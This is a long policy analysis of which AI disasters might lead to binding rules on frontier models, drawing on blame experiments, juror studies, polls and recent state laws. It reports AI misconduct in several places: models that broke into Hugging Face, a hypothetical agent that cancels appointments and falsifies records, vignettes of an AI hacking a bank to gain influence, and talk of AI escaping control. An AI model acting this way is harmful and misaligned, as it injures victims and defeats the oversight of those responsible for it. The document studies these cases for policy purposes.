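# Which AI Disasters Would Lead to Regulation of Frontier Models

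## How an AI disaster could lead to rules on frontier models

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. They write software, answer scientific questions and increasingly carry out tasks on their own by using other programs. A small number of companies build them, and lawmakers usually identify them by the computing power or money used to train them. Few governments have imposed binding safety duties on these companies. Many people who work on AI policy expect that to change only after an accident or an attack, but an AI disaster could just as well lead to rules on hospitals, political advertising or stock trading that place no new duties on the companies.

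### Parties and rules

Three parties can be responsible for a harm: the developer, the deployer and the misuser. The developer is the company that trains the model. The deployer is the organisation that uses the model in a product or service, such as a bank that runs its helpline on another company's model. OpenAI is both a developer and a deployer, because it trains its models and also sells ChatGPT. A misuser is a person or group that deliberately uses a model to do harm, such as a fraudster who has it write letters in the name of a victim's bank.

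A frontier rule places a binding duty on developers concerning the model itself, such as testing, outside audits, incident reports or containment during development. It may also let the state order a shutdown. An application rule covers one use, industry or kind of content, whatever the underlying model. A frontier rule is like a crash-test standard, which binds a car's manufacturer no matter who buys the car, while an application rule is like a taxi licence, which binds only people who carry passengers for money. The law firm ZwillGen (2025) reported that some US states were taking up uses such as companion chatbots, mental health treatment and automated decision-making, while others drafted bills on frontier models.

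### Four questions

A trigger is an event that gives lawmakers the occasion to pass a rule. Whether an event becomes the trigger for a frontier rule depends on four things:

- Plausibility: could it happen, given what models can do now or will soon do?
- Attribution: would investigators establish, or the public accept, that AI was a cause?
- Blame: would people hold the developer at fault, or would they stop at the deployer or the misuser?
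- Remedy: is the measure that lawmakers have ready a frontier rule?

Attributing a disaster to AI does not always lead people to blame the developer, since everyone can agree that an AI system caused a death and still fault the hospital that relied on it. Attribution, blame and remedy are also less likely to all lead toward a frontier rule than any one of them is alone. If each had even odds of doing so and the three were independent, one such event in eight would end in a frontier rule. Those odds are only an illustration, and the three will not be independent in real cases. For example, a senator who has already drafted a model-testing bill has a reason to blame the developer.

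In a hypothetical case, a hospital group buys a scheduling agent, an AI system that takes actions through software with limited step-by-step direction. The vendor built the agent on another company's frontier model. Managers tell the agent to shorten the waiting list, and it starts cancelling follow-up appointments that patients have not confirmed. By the time nurses notice three weeks later, nine patients have died.

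The case is plausible because hospitals already use scheduling software and agents can already operate it. The cancellations are also easy to attribute to the agent, since they are logged under its account. But the blame falls mainly on the hospital. The coroner asks why nobody checked the cancellations and learns that managers had moved the clerk who used to do it. The software firm is blamed next because it wrote the agent's instructions. The developer is further removed, having sold a general-purpose model to the firm, which then sold a product to the hospital. Health officials already oversee hospitals, so they can quickly require a person to sign off on every cancellation. The law changes after nine deaths, but the developer's duties stay the same.

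Rules on frontier models would be more likely if investigators found that the agent had falsified appointment records after a clerk queried them, and that the developer had seen its model falsify records in its own tests and released it anyway. The fault would then affect every product that uses the model, and the developer could be blamed. The outcome would still depend on whether a bill had already been drafted. If a bill on pre-release testing were waiting in committee, its sponsor would get a hearing within days. If there were none, officials would probably still choose the hospital rule, because they can write it quickly.

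### The MIRI criteria

In 2026, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants an immediate halt to work on more capable general AI, asked a related question about which warning shots would succeed. In AI safety, a warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that could prompt action, though an EA Forum entry reserves the term for a global catastrophe that lowers the risk of a worse one by raising concern. The researchers' eight criteria line up with the four questions roughly as follows.

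| Criterion | What it requires | Nearest question |
|---|---|---|
| Likely | The event is plausible on current understanding | Plausibility |
| Timely | It comes before the chance of an effective response has closed | Plausibility |
| Attribution | People see AI as a cause, whether or not it was | Attribution |
| Visceral | People notice the event and it makes an impression | Blame |
| Sudden | The effects arrive within a short time, so that society has a "moment" | Blame |
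| Unexpected | It falls well outside what observers thought plausible | Blame |
| Backlash | It turns people against further AI development | Blame |
| Response availability | A worked-out policy exists, with well-placed advocates | Remedy |

Whether a disaster is visceral, sudden and unexpected affects whether people insist on finding someone to blame at all. The MIRI researchers' discussion of armed robots shows how an event can meet one of these criteria but not another. Footage of a machine hunting a person is about as visceral as an image can be, but armed robots have been introduced in steps small enough for people to get used to. Drones delivered tear gas in 2018 and again in 2024, causing regional outrage but no lasting response, and the press covers robotic assaults in Ukraine as defence-industry news. Backlash is also doubtful because Ukraine's general staff credits robots with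 cutting casualties by up to 30 percent, and a public that sees machines destroyed instead of its soldiers killed will tend to want more of them.

Two differences between the schemes affect the verdicts. The MIRI researchers want a response strong enough to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. An event that produced only a law on incident reports would fall well short for them, even though such a law is a frontier rule. Their backlash criterion is also stricter than blame, because people can fault one developer for a careless release and remain enthusiastic about AI.

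They also leave response availability out of their grades because they think it depends little on the particular event. The hospital case gives a reason to doubt that, since the kind of event partly determines the remedy. A health regulator would handle deaths on a ward and already has health rules to apply, but no such regulator is in place for a model that escapes its developer's own laboratory.

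### Whether disasters produce rules at all

The hopeful view is that a disaster could lead to rules because officials find it easier to respond to a failure everyone has seen than to justify rules against an abstract danger. *Preparing for a Warning Shot*, an essay that predates the agent break-ins of July 2026, argues that pauses, limits on deployment and mandatory oversight may become open to discussion only after a concrete incident. It quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that much more significant action "will depend on stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*, reported that some security experts thought policymakers would act only after a "Three Mile Island for AI", a reference to the 1979 reactor accident in Pennsylvania.

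Some campaigners for a pause in AI development reply that people cannot learn from an event they have no way to interpret. One imagines an AI that runs intensive-care machines and decides that its patients would be better off dead. Thousands die, but the news comes out one hospital at a time. One hospital blames a power cut and another a faulty firmware update, while a bereaved family suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on, and the country may end up arguing about end-of-life care instead of AI. On this account, the release of ChatGPT in 2022 worked as a warning because nearly everyone had believed that computers could not talk like that, and saw that they were wrong.

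People can look at the same event and disagree about whether it was a warning shot. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, some observers saw an early sign of danger, but Microsoft patched the behaviour as a bug and other people set the threats to music. A near-miss, an event that could have caused mass harm but failed or was resisted in time, divides people in the same way. Some think disaster was close, and others think nothing happened. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* adds that political groups now get their news through separate feeds and, in effect, live in different realities.

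The objection that harm is hard to attribute to AI is stronger for slow or scattered harms than for an event with a named actor. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face disclosed an attack by an autonomous agent, and five days later OpenAI identified the models as its own. Attribution therefore didn't depend on a theory of AI risk, but how to interpret the incident was less settled. A commentary in Lawfare complained that OpenAI had emphasized the models' extraordinary capability and not mentioned negligence, so that "the apology doubles as an advertisement".

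A disaster could instead bring more investment in AI. If Anyone Builds It's *Will there be warning shots?*, an online companion to a book that calls for a halt to superintelligence research, imagines a terrorist who makes a bioweapon with AI help. Developers could respond that the technology had fallen into the wrong hands and that they must hurry to build better pandemic defences. If the terrorist had to trick the model first, developers could say that it was too stupid to notice and that the solution is a smarter one. In a milder example from July 2026, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Kahn and Forlini that defenders need open models without restrictions, because the guardrails on closed ones block legitimate security work.

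The same companion text describes COVID-19 as a wasted warning, since research that makes viruses more dangerous continued largely unhindered. It also describes an exception, in which some American officials who already wanted to topple Iraq's government used the attacks of 11 September 2001 to do it, although Iraq had little to do with them. A prepared remedy with determined backers can apparently lead to action even when attribution is weak and blame is misplaced, so the remedy seems to matter more than its place at the end of the chain suggests.

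In *Warning Shots: A Theory* (2026), the AI researcher David Scott Krueger disputed the premise that people must die before governments regulate frontier models. He argued that most people already care but are not paying attention, so less harmful incidents (he named the Hugging Face break-in), public statements by experts or job losses could be enough. He also thinks the usual comparisons mislead. Politicians could wait for most past disasters to happen before acting because their own lives were not at stake, he argues, whereas a single AI incident could kill everyone, including them. He prefers to compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose destructive power governments understood before the first detonation.

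The nuclear example supports his argument less than he thinks. Governments that understood the bomb early responded by building it, and the United States and the Soviet Union both professed to want disarmament but never agreed on the details. His point about attention has better support. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Kahn and Forlini that the Hugging Face attack might not prompt regulation by itself, but that American regulators had already had several such moments in a few months. One of them had led to binding action even though it had no known victims. In June 2026 the US government briefly put export controls on two Anthropic models after Amazon found a way around the safeguards on one of them. It lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic had strengthened those safeguards. The controls were an emergency order on one company, however, not a standing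 rule for developers.

### Frontier rules that came without a disaster

Governments have adopted four laws on frontier models without a disaster to prompt them. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to developers of models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must test their models, including by simulated attack, reduce the risks they find, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission's original draft of 2021 had no such tier. Negotiators agreed on it in December 2023, a year after the release of ChatGPT brought general-purpose models to public attention.

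California followed with SB 53 in September 2025. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to the appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The statute's findings, in AGORA's copy, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), cite an expert report to the governor and testimony at legislative hearings. They describe AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possibilities and cite no actual incident.

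New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, in March 2026, an amended version that takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 on 6 July 2026, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, SB 315 shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, and sets penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

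Frontier rules can therefore pass without a disaster, but the history of these laws suggests that a disaster may still matter for strict ones. California's legislature passed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but the governor vetoed it, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) recounts. Hochul objected that New York's bill put broad obligations on large models without enough precision, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes how amendments brought it into line with California's. In Utah, even a disclosure bill failed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that HB 286 cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the Trump administration wrote to oppose it.

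Illinois is the weakest of the four examples of a law passed without prior harm. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) quotes the House sponsor, Daniel Didech, as saying, "We have already seen the first AI-inspired mass shooting." He also cited the use of AI systems in an attack on a municipal water utility, though he didn't place either event in Illinois, and alluded to Mythos, an Anthropic model that the company had judged too dangerous to release to the public. None of these was a national disaster, but he could cite them to anyone who called the dangers theoretical, which is close to what Krueger would predict. The bill also had the support of OpenAI and Anthropic and passed the House unanimously. Lawmakers may need a smaller shock, or none, when the largest developers have already agreed to the terms.

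California's definition of a critical safety incident covers loss of control over a model only if someone dies or is injured, and its other entries are similarly narrow. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) cites the July 2026 break-in as evidence that governments need stronger information-sharing requirements. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI, who helped shape the Illinois bill, described a gap in that state's audits to Dougherty. Auditors will check whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, but a developer can do that and still release something dangerous. Wisor would like outsiders to judge whether a model is ready for release, a power that none of the three state laws grants.

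## How people divide blame between user, deployer and developer

The best evidence on whom people would blame for an AI disaster comes from experiments in which volunteers read about an invented incident and judge everyone involved. They read only a paragraph or two and don't hear the weeks of competing statements from companies and officials that follow a real disaster, so their answers are closer to first reactions than to settled opinion.

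### A bank hack, with and without orders

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, ran five studies with British and American volunteers. All used versions of one story, in which a general-purpose AI system with millions of users hacks hundreds of accounts at the fictional Zonda National Bank, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars. The only human in the basic version is a user named Henry Brown. Participants scored each party from 0 to 100 on how much it caused the loss, how much it was to blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also estimated how likely the loss would have been without that party. Scores did not have to add up to 100 across parties, so a participant could blame all of them heavily.

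Fifty people read the basic story, in which Brown asks the AI to "generate money quickly" and the AI decides by itself that hacking the bank is the best way. On average they gave the AI 78 for blame and Brown 45. For causation they gave the AI 80 and Brown 42. In their written explanations, they mentioned intent or foresight most often (26 percent of responses), followed by the AI's autonomy (20 percent) and norm-breaking (18 percent).

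Carro and Lagnado then recruited 159 people and varied how much the AI decided. (The reported group sizes of 54, 56 and 52 add up to 162, so one of the counts must be slightly off.) In one version, Brown is a criminal who tells the AI to "generate money quickly by infiltrating accounts at Zonda National Bank". Another version repeats the basic story. In the version where the AI decides the most, Brown tells it about his political projects and his hope of funding a campaign, but requests nothing. The AI concludes that money would increase its own influence and hacks the bank.

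When Brown ordered the crime, participants gave him a blame score of 87 and the AI 47. When the AI picked the means, it scored 74 and Brown 50. When the AI picked the goal as well, the scores were almost the same, at 73 for the AI and 49 for Brown. Participants blamed an AI that sought power on its own account no more than one that took a vague request too far, although much of the worry in AI safety is about the first kind. They cared about whether a human had ordered the crime. Brown's 49 in that last case is odd, since he had broken no law and asked for nothing. Participants may have blamed him because the story had no other person to blame.

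In the next study, 160 new participants read versions in which the AI gives the instructions and Brown does the hacking. When the AI ordered the hack, Brown scored 87 for blame and the AI scored 57. When the AI told him only to make money and he chose to hack the bank, he scored 94 and the AI scored 26. An AI that made the same choice had scored 74, so people seem to blame a person more than a machine for the same act. If a disaster involves someone who knowingly carried out an AI's suggestion, that person will probably take most of the blame.

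### Adding the developer

None of those versions mentions the AI's developer. Carro and Lagnado added one in a further study of 160 people and analyzed the answers of 159. In the ordered version, the developer's own security tests had shown that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but the developer released it anyway to get ahead of competitors. In the unordered version, the developer had not tested the AI to the accepted standard, and experts said proper tests could have predicted the failure. The table compares the average blame scores with those from the versions without a developer.

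| Version of the story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hack | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| User orders the hack, developer ignored its test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| AI picks the hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
| AI picks the hack, developer did too little testing | 36 | 68 | 82 |
| AI picks the hack and the goal | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |

The developer received about the same blame whether or not the user, Brown, had criminal intent. When Brown had not ordered the hacking, the developer's average blame score was almost 14 points higher than that of the AI that did it, although Carro and Lagnado write at one point as though the AI received more blame. Brown's score fell from 50 to 36 when the story included a developer, even though the new story made him look worse, because he had left the AI running while he went grocery shopping and the developer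 expected users to supervise it. When Brown had ordered the hacking, he scored 88 and the developer scored 78, and adding the developer did not lower his score.

Participants also thought the developer was better able than the criminal to foresee the harm. In the ordered version they rated the developer's foresight at 81 and Brown's at 71, presumably because a company that has tested its product knows what it can do, while a criminal may not know whether his instruction will work. They put the likelihood of the loss at 59 out of 100 without Brown's involvement, but at only 29 without the developer's. In other words, many of them thought another customer would have caused much the same loss. People who think so have a reason to want the model regulated, since jailing Brown would leave it just as dangerous.

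Participants in these studies blamed the AI more when it acted independently, but they also blamed the developer heavily. They therefore left no "responsibility gap", which some philosophers have worried would arise when a system acts so independently that nobody can answer for what it does. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people look for a human with at least some control over the system, and that adding such a person changes how they judge the other humans much more than how they judge the AI.

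These figures support the case for frontier rules less than they appear to, because the developer is careless in both versions. It ignores a warning in one and does too little testing in the other. The experiment therefore cannot show how people would judge a developer that had tested its model thoroughly, published the results and blocked requests to attack banks, if a criminal then got around the block. They might still score it at 78, because they think whoever makes a dangerous thing is responsible for it, or they might score it at 20. A version with a careful developer would settle this and separate the effect of the carelessness from the effect of the order.

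The story also says that an investigation found the carelessness. Real developers rarely admit as much. For example, OpenAI's apology for the Hugging Face break-in, which Lawfare criticised, admitted less. People who hear only the developer's account may judge the developer less harshly than these participants did.

### Splitting the model from the tool

Many AI agents combine a language model, which interprets the request and plans the steps, with a tool that carries them out. In their last study, Carro and Lagnado told 160 people that the language model had turned Brown's request into steps and that the tool had then taken the credentials and moved the money. When the AI had picked the hack, participants rated the tool's blame at 79, the language model's at 70 and Brown's at 28. When Brown had ordered it, they rated his blame at 93 and that of the two parts at about 50 and 48.

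Participants put slightly more blame on the part closest to the harm, just as people tend to blame the person who carries out an instruction more than the person who gives it. If they judged companies the same way, the deployer that built the agent would take somewhat more blame than the developer of the model inside it. That is a guess, because the story names no companies and the gap is only nine points. If it is right, it is another reason people might blame the software firm for the scheduling agent in the hospital case without also blaming the model's developer.

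Brown's blame score in the unordered version dropped from 50 to 28 when the story split the AI into two parts, a larger fall than when the developer entered the story. Participants had no fixed total to divide, so they could have blamed the software without blaming him less. They seem to have held each party less responsible as the number of possible culprits grew. Real AI disasters will usually have more possible culprits than any of these stories, because cloud providers, contractors and security staff may also be involved.

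### When the law removes the AI from the list

An AI system cannot be a defendant or pay damages in American courts, so a jury that faults the AI must assign that share of the blame elsewhere. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how jurors do this by asking 199 American volunteers, all with at least a bachelor's degree, to act as jurors in invented lawsuits. Each read two of four cases in which an accident had cost someone $100,000. In one, a restaurant owner asks an AI system to fix his slow website. The system frees up space by deleting old files, most of which belong to the neighbour who shares his server. In another, an editor uploads a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduces long passages for strangers.

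Participants in the experiment first divided 100 percent of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company behind it. They then learned that the AI could not bear legal fault and divided the 100 percent again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money and divided the fault once more. The company had both developed and deployed the AI in every case, so the results don't show how jurors would split fault between a developer and a separate deployer.

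Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36 percent) gave the AI some of the fault at least once. Participants faulted the AI more often when it had clearly helped cause the harm, in about 40 percent of answers on the leaked novel and 37 percent on the deleted files. They faulted it in 16 percent of answers on a fake kidnapping call, in which nobody could show that the scammer had used the AI's recording, and in 10 percent on a diet plan that a doctor had judged safe.

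How much of the AI's fault moved to the company depends on the baseline. Suppose a juror first assigns 10 percent of the fault to the victim, 40 to the company, 35 to the user and 15 to the AI. If the company takes on the AI's share, the victim, company and user end up with 10, 55 and 35 percent. If the juror instead scales up the three remaining shares in proportion, they become about 12, 47 and 41 percent. One participant who started with the same division as this juror ended with 25, 30 and 45 percent, so the company's share fell by ten points once the AI was no longer on the list.

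Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage". If the company is expected to take on all of the AI's fault, 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73 percent) leaked some of it to the victim, the user or both. If everyone else's share is instead expected to grow in proportion, 26 of 95 answers (27 percent) gave the victim, the user or both a larger increase than that. The lower figure seems the better guide to public opinion, because a juror who scales up every share has not changed their mind about anyone. Other participants thought the company should take on the AI's share. One wrote, "If a machine cannot be held accountable, then its creator should bear the burden."

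Carro and Lagnado's developer was careless, and two of the four cases partly fill the gap this leaves. In the fake kidnapping and diet cases, the company played no part in causing the harm. In the groups for which Nguyen and colleagues report the figure, 85 and 91 percent of answers assigned the company zero fault when the AI was not on the list of parties to blame. People evidently do not blame an AI company just because its product appears in the story. But the products in these two cases did no harm, so neither shows how people judge a careful company whose product causes harm.

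Participants did not rate the bank's conduct in Carro and Lagnado's story, but the owner of the deleted files received 41 percent of the fault on average in the second phase. He had ignored two emails advising him to back them up. Organisations that run old software or ignore warnings could lose public sympathy in the same way after a real attack.

Learning what the percentages meant in dollars made little difference to participants' answers. In the last phase, some participants were told, for example, that a victim with any fault would receive nothing. Only 10 of 258 answers from people who had learned such a rule crossed a threshold that changed the payment.

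### Polls that merge developer and deployer

After reports that AI systems had gained unauthorised access to the internet and to other organisations' computers during internal testing, YouGov asked Britons who bore the most responsibility. Most (56 percent) named the company that built and deployed the system. Another 14 percent chose the individual researchers or engineers, 8 percent government or regulators, and 7 percent the company whose systems the AI had breached, while 14 percent did not know. The share naming the company varied little by age, but over-65s were more likely to blame the individual staff (21 percent, against 10 to 14 percent in other age groups).

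The phrase "built and deployed" combines the developer and the deployer in one answer. That suits internal testing, where the same company trains and runs the model, but it means the 56 percent can't be applied to a case like the hospital's, where the two are different organisations. The incidents also involved no criminal for respondents to blame. The result is good evidence that people blame a developer whose model escapes its internal tests, but weak evidence about what they would think if a customer's agent went wrong.

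A larger American experiment has the same problem of treating the developer and deployer as one option. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 815 people rank the user, "the developer or deployer" and the AI itself by responsibility for a series of harms, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Participants then read several pages about AI and ranked the three again for similar harms. Some read passages in which models "think" and "make decisions", and others read the same passages without that language. The difference in wording had little or no effect on the rankings.

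That result bears on a common worry that describing AI in human terms shifts blame away from companies. Nguyen and colleagues report a compatible finding that participants who credited everyday AI systems with more planning, self-control or feeling were at most slightly more inclined to blame the AI. The question is still open, though, because Carro and Lagnado cite a 2024 study in which people who saw more of a mind in an AI blamed it more and the human less. One reading session is also a weak test of language that people meet every day.

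Hou and colleagues gave another 97 of the 815 participants articles about catastrophic risks from AI. These readers became more negative about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but their rankings of the user and the company stayed about the same. The result for the AI itself was inconclusive. Alarming coverage after a disaster might therefore make people more negative about AI without making them more likely to blame its developer. The facts about what the developer did probably affect blame more.

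### The moral crumple zone and why results conflict

In 2019 Madeleine Clare Elish used the phrase "moral crumple zone" for the way the nearest human operator absorbs too much of the responsibility when an automated system fails, which protects the system and its makers as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside. In the hospital case, that operator would be a clerk who had to approve 400 cancellations a day and approved the fatal ones. Nguyen and colleagues compare their leaked blame to Elish's idea. Brown fits it less well, because he was the nearest human to the unordered hack but participants blamed the distant developer more than twice as much. However, Brown was a customer, and the experiments did not test the case Elish had in mind because no one in them played an employee whose job was to watch the machine.

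An earlier driving study by Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020) gives some support to the crumple zone idea. Participants read about a pedestrian killed by a car that a human and a machine were driving together. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, they blamed the machine less. The researchers warned that the public would under-react to faulty automation and that juries might fail to set proper safety standards. They suggested that federal law might have to set them instead. If they are right, weak public blame is a reason for rules, although it also makes them harder to pass.

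By contrast, Matija Franklin and colleagues found in 2021 that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested. Another 2021 study, by Michael Stuart and Markus Kneer, compared a human, a corporation and a robot that made the same decision, but later summaries disagree about what it found. Carro and Lagnado report that the robot received less blame, while Nguyen and colleagues describe the blame as relatively similar for all three.

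Some of the conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. Carro and Lagnado found that people blame an AI more than a user who made an innocent request, but less than a human who committed the same crime. Their results also resemble Awad's. When the user didn't order the hack, only the AI did something clearly wrong, and people blamed it more than the user. When the user ordered it, both did wrong, and people blamed the AI less than the user. Franklin's result is harder to reconcile with these, because people blamed automated drivers more than human ones. People may expect more of a machine whose makers promise that it drives safely.

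The way the question is asked explains more of the conflict. Brown and the developer could both score above 75 because each had a separate scale. Jurors who divide 100 percent must take a point from the company for every point they give the victim. YouGov's respondents had to choose one main culprit, so the results don't show how many also blamed someone else. Answers also depend on whether researchers ask about fault or money. Nguyen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Gabriel Lima and colleagues in which people held both developers and users responsible for harm by machines but expected developers to pay more.

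### Predicting blame for an ordered and an unordered attack

Suppose a gang orders an AI agent to empty a bank's accounts. In a separate case, a shopkeeper asks his agent to raise some cash, and it also empties a bank's accounts. In both cases, the developer was careless in the way Carro and Lagnado describe. Dividing each party's blame score by the total for its case gives rough shares. The shares in the table leave out the AI, as a court would. The developer's share is lower if the AI's portion is split between the user and the developer in proportion to their own shares, and higher if the developer takes all of it.

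| Share of blame (percent) | Ordered by the gang | Not ordered |
|---|---|---|
| User | 41 | 19 |
| AI | 23 | 37 |
| Developer | 36 | 44 |
| Developer, with the AI's portion divided in proportion | 47 | 69 |
| Developer, with all of the AI's portion | 59 | 81 |

These estimates are crude, because participants were not dividing a fixed total, and leakage of the kind Nguyen and colleagues found could push the developer's share below both. The ranking is more reliable than the numbers. For the ordered attack, the gang and the developer should each end up with roughly half the blame. The public can see the gang as the villain, and lawmakers can respond with longer sentences or tighter security rules for banks. For the unordered attack, the developer should end up with at least two-thirds, because the shopkeeper only made a vague request and walked away.

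Both predictions would change if the developer had been careful. The gang would probably take most of the blame for an attack that got past good safeguards. The shopkeeper's case is harder to predict, because someone has to take the AI's 37 percent of the blame and he is a poor candidate. I expect much of that share would fall on even a careful developer, but no experiment here has tested this.

The prediction also changes if a software firm built the shopkeeper's agent on another company's model. Nguyen and colleagues leave the two companies to divide responsibility through contracts and settlements, which may be sensible for a court but doesn't show what voters would think. The slightly higher score for the agentic tool suggests that the software firm would get more of the blame. If so, lawmakers could satisfy much of the public with a rule on firms that sell agents, and the developer could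 avoid a frontier rule even though its model chose to rob the bank.

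## Whether an incident changes what the public wants

After an AI disaster, lawmakers will consider what voters want as well as whom they blame. Large majorities of Americans already favoured binding rules on frontier models before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An incident can add little to that support, but it could make people care more about the rules or want stricter ones.

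### Support before the July 2026 break-in

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters from opt-in online panels, conducted on 10 and 11 June. Most of the questions asked them to choose between two policies. In the main question, 78 percent chose requiring companies to build safety and security measures into their most advanced models, including guardrails against bioweapons and against AI escaping human control. Eight percent chose no regulation, with users responsible for anything illegal they did.

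Later in June, 1,690 adults gave even higher support to three frontier rules in Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026).

| Poll | Proposal | For (percent) | Against (percent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | Companies must publish safety test results for their most powerful systems | 89 | 11 |
| Verasight | Independent reviewers must examine those systems | 89 | 11 |
| Verasight | Government may block the release of a risky system | 81 | About 20 |
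| AI Policy Institute | The most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch | 86 | 6 |
| AI Policy Institute | Mandatory standards instead of no regulation | 78 | 8 |
| AI Policy Institute | Required government review instead of voluntary review | 65 | 22 |
| AI Policy Institute | Federal national-security testing | 59 | 23 |

The wording probably explains much of the range. Verasight's respondents could approve every proposal without giving anything up, and its published results show no undecided group. Many of the AI Policy Institute's questions made people choose between a proposal and an alternative, and respondents could say they were not sure. The institute found that 57 percent of respondents chose to ban a local data centre when the only other choice was a centre with no AI rules, but 38 percent did when the other choice was a centre with safety rules.

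Democrats and Republicans differed by at most six points on the institute's main safety questions, and Verasight found that 83 percent of Democrats and 80 percent of Republicans favoured letting the government block a release.

The government was in a dispute with Anthropic over the safety of a new model while Verasight was polling in June 2026, but most people had not followed the dispute closely. When Verasight asked whether they trusted the government or Anthropic more to judge the model, 56 percent said they did not know enough to have an opinion.

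### Why support has little room to rise

When nearly everyone already agrees with a proposal, new evidence cannot raise agreement much (a ceiling effect). If an incident won over a quarter of the 11 percent who opposed publishing test results, support would rise by less than three points, about the size of Verasight's margin of error. A poll could easily miss that rise, even though it would be a large shift among opponents.

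How strongly people support regulation has more room to change than how many support it. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), 55 percent strongly supported publication of test results and 45 percent strongly supported the power to block a release. In April, YouGov's *AI poll results* (2026) found that 48 percent wanted AI much more regulated and 27 percent wanted it somewhat more regulated. After an incident, people in the second group could move to the first without changing the total who want more regulation.

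The priority people give to AI has even more room to rise. In a 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries, respondents ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, who report the survey in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), argue that officials and interest groups mostly decide the outcome when the public cares little about an issue. That would help explain why such large majorities had not produced a federal law. On this view, an incident would matter by leading voters to hold politicians to a preference they already had.

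Support for stricter measures also has much room to grow. Only 21 percent of the AI Policy Institute's respondents preferred a ban on systems more powerful than today's to mandatory standards. An incident could therefore make a ban much more popular while leaving support for safety testing almost unchanged.

### Experiments on AI incidents

Researchers can test whether an incident changes people's views by showing an account of it to a randomly chosen group and comparing their answers with those of people who did not see it. Such tests seem to be rare. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2024) came closest, with an experiment on 1,985 Americans in June 2024. One group of 497 read short examples of campaigns using AI to deceive voters, and another 497 read nothing. Two other groups read about campaigns using AI for office work or for reaching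 voters.

The researchers then asked whether governments should immediately halt and temporarily ban the development and use of powerful AI. Of those who had read nothing, 29 percent agreed, compared with 38 percent of those who had read about deception. Given the size of the groups, the true effect is plausibly between about 3 and 15 points. Those who had read the deception examples also more strongly supported strict oversight of AI in elections and putting safety ahead of innovation.

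A second experiment, with 4,451 Democrats, Republicans and independents, varied whether the deceptive candidates were Democrats or Republicans. None of the groups' opinions of the accused party fell significantly, but Democrats became more likely to want AI development halted whichever party was at fault. People can apparently want the technology stopped without thinking less of the party that misused it, which suggests that even harm from one narrow use of AI could raise support for rules on the models themselves.

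The study does not show support for a frontier rule. Jungherr and colleagues asked about a complete halt, which is much stricter than testing or audits, and did not make people choose between a halt and a rule on political advertising. Participants read several brief examples instead of an account of one event with victims and an investigation. The researchers think short texts may understate the effect of repeated, emotional coverage. But the effect may also fade, and they asked their questions only once.

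### The Hugging Face story in a message test

Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that heard about a real incident. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show how they feel about each part of a script as they listen. Engagious held separate groups for conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women on 28 and 29 July, then ran a second round on 13 and 20 August.

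The July script tried to make catastrophic risk believable by citing warnings from AI company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For August, Engagious replaced the warnings with a simple account of the Hugging Face break-in and reported a "sizable persuasive effect". Participants no longer dismissed future dangers as scaremongering. Many were horrified, and some compared the story to films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

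The story seems to have changed what conservatives thought could happen more than which rules they would accept, as the ceiling effect would predict. Participants in July had already supported all six proposed measures, which included federal testing, incident reports and a kill switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. In both rounds, conservatives were more receptive to specific measures than to "more regulation" because they distrusted bureaucracy, though they grudgingly accepted regulation after the August script.

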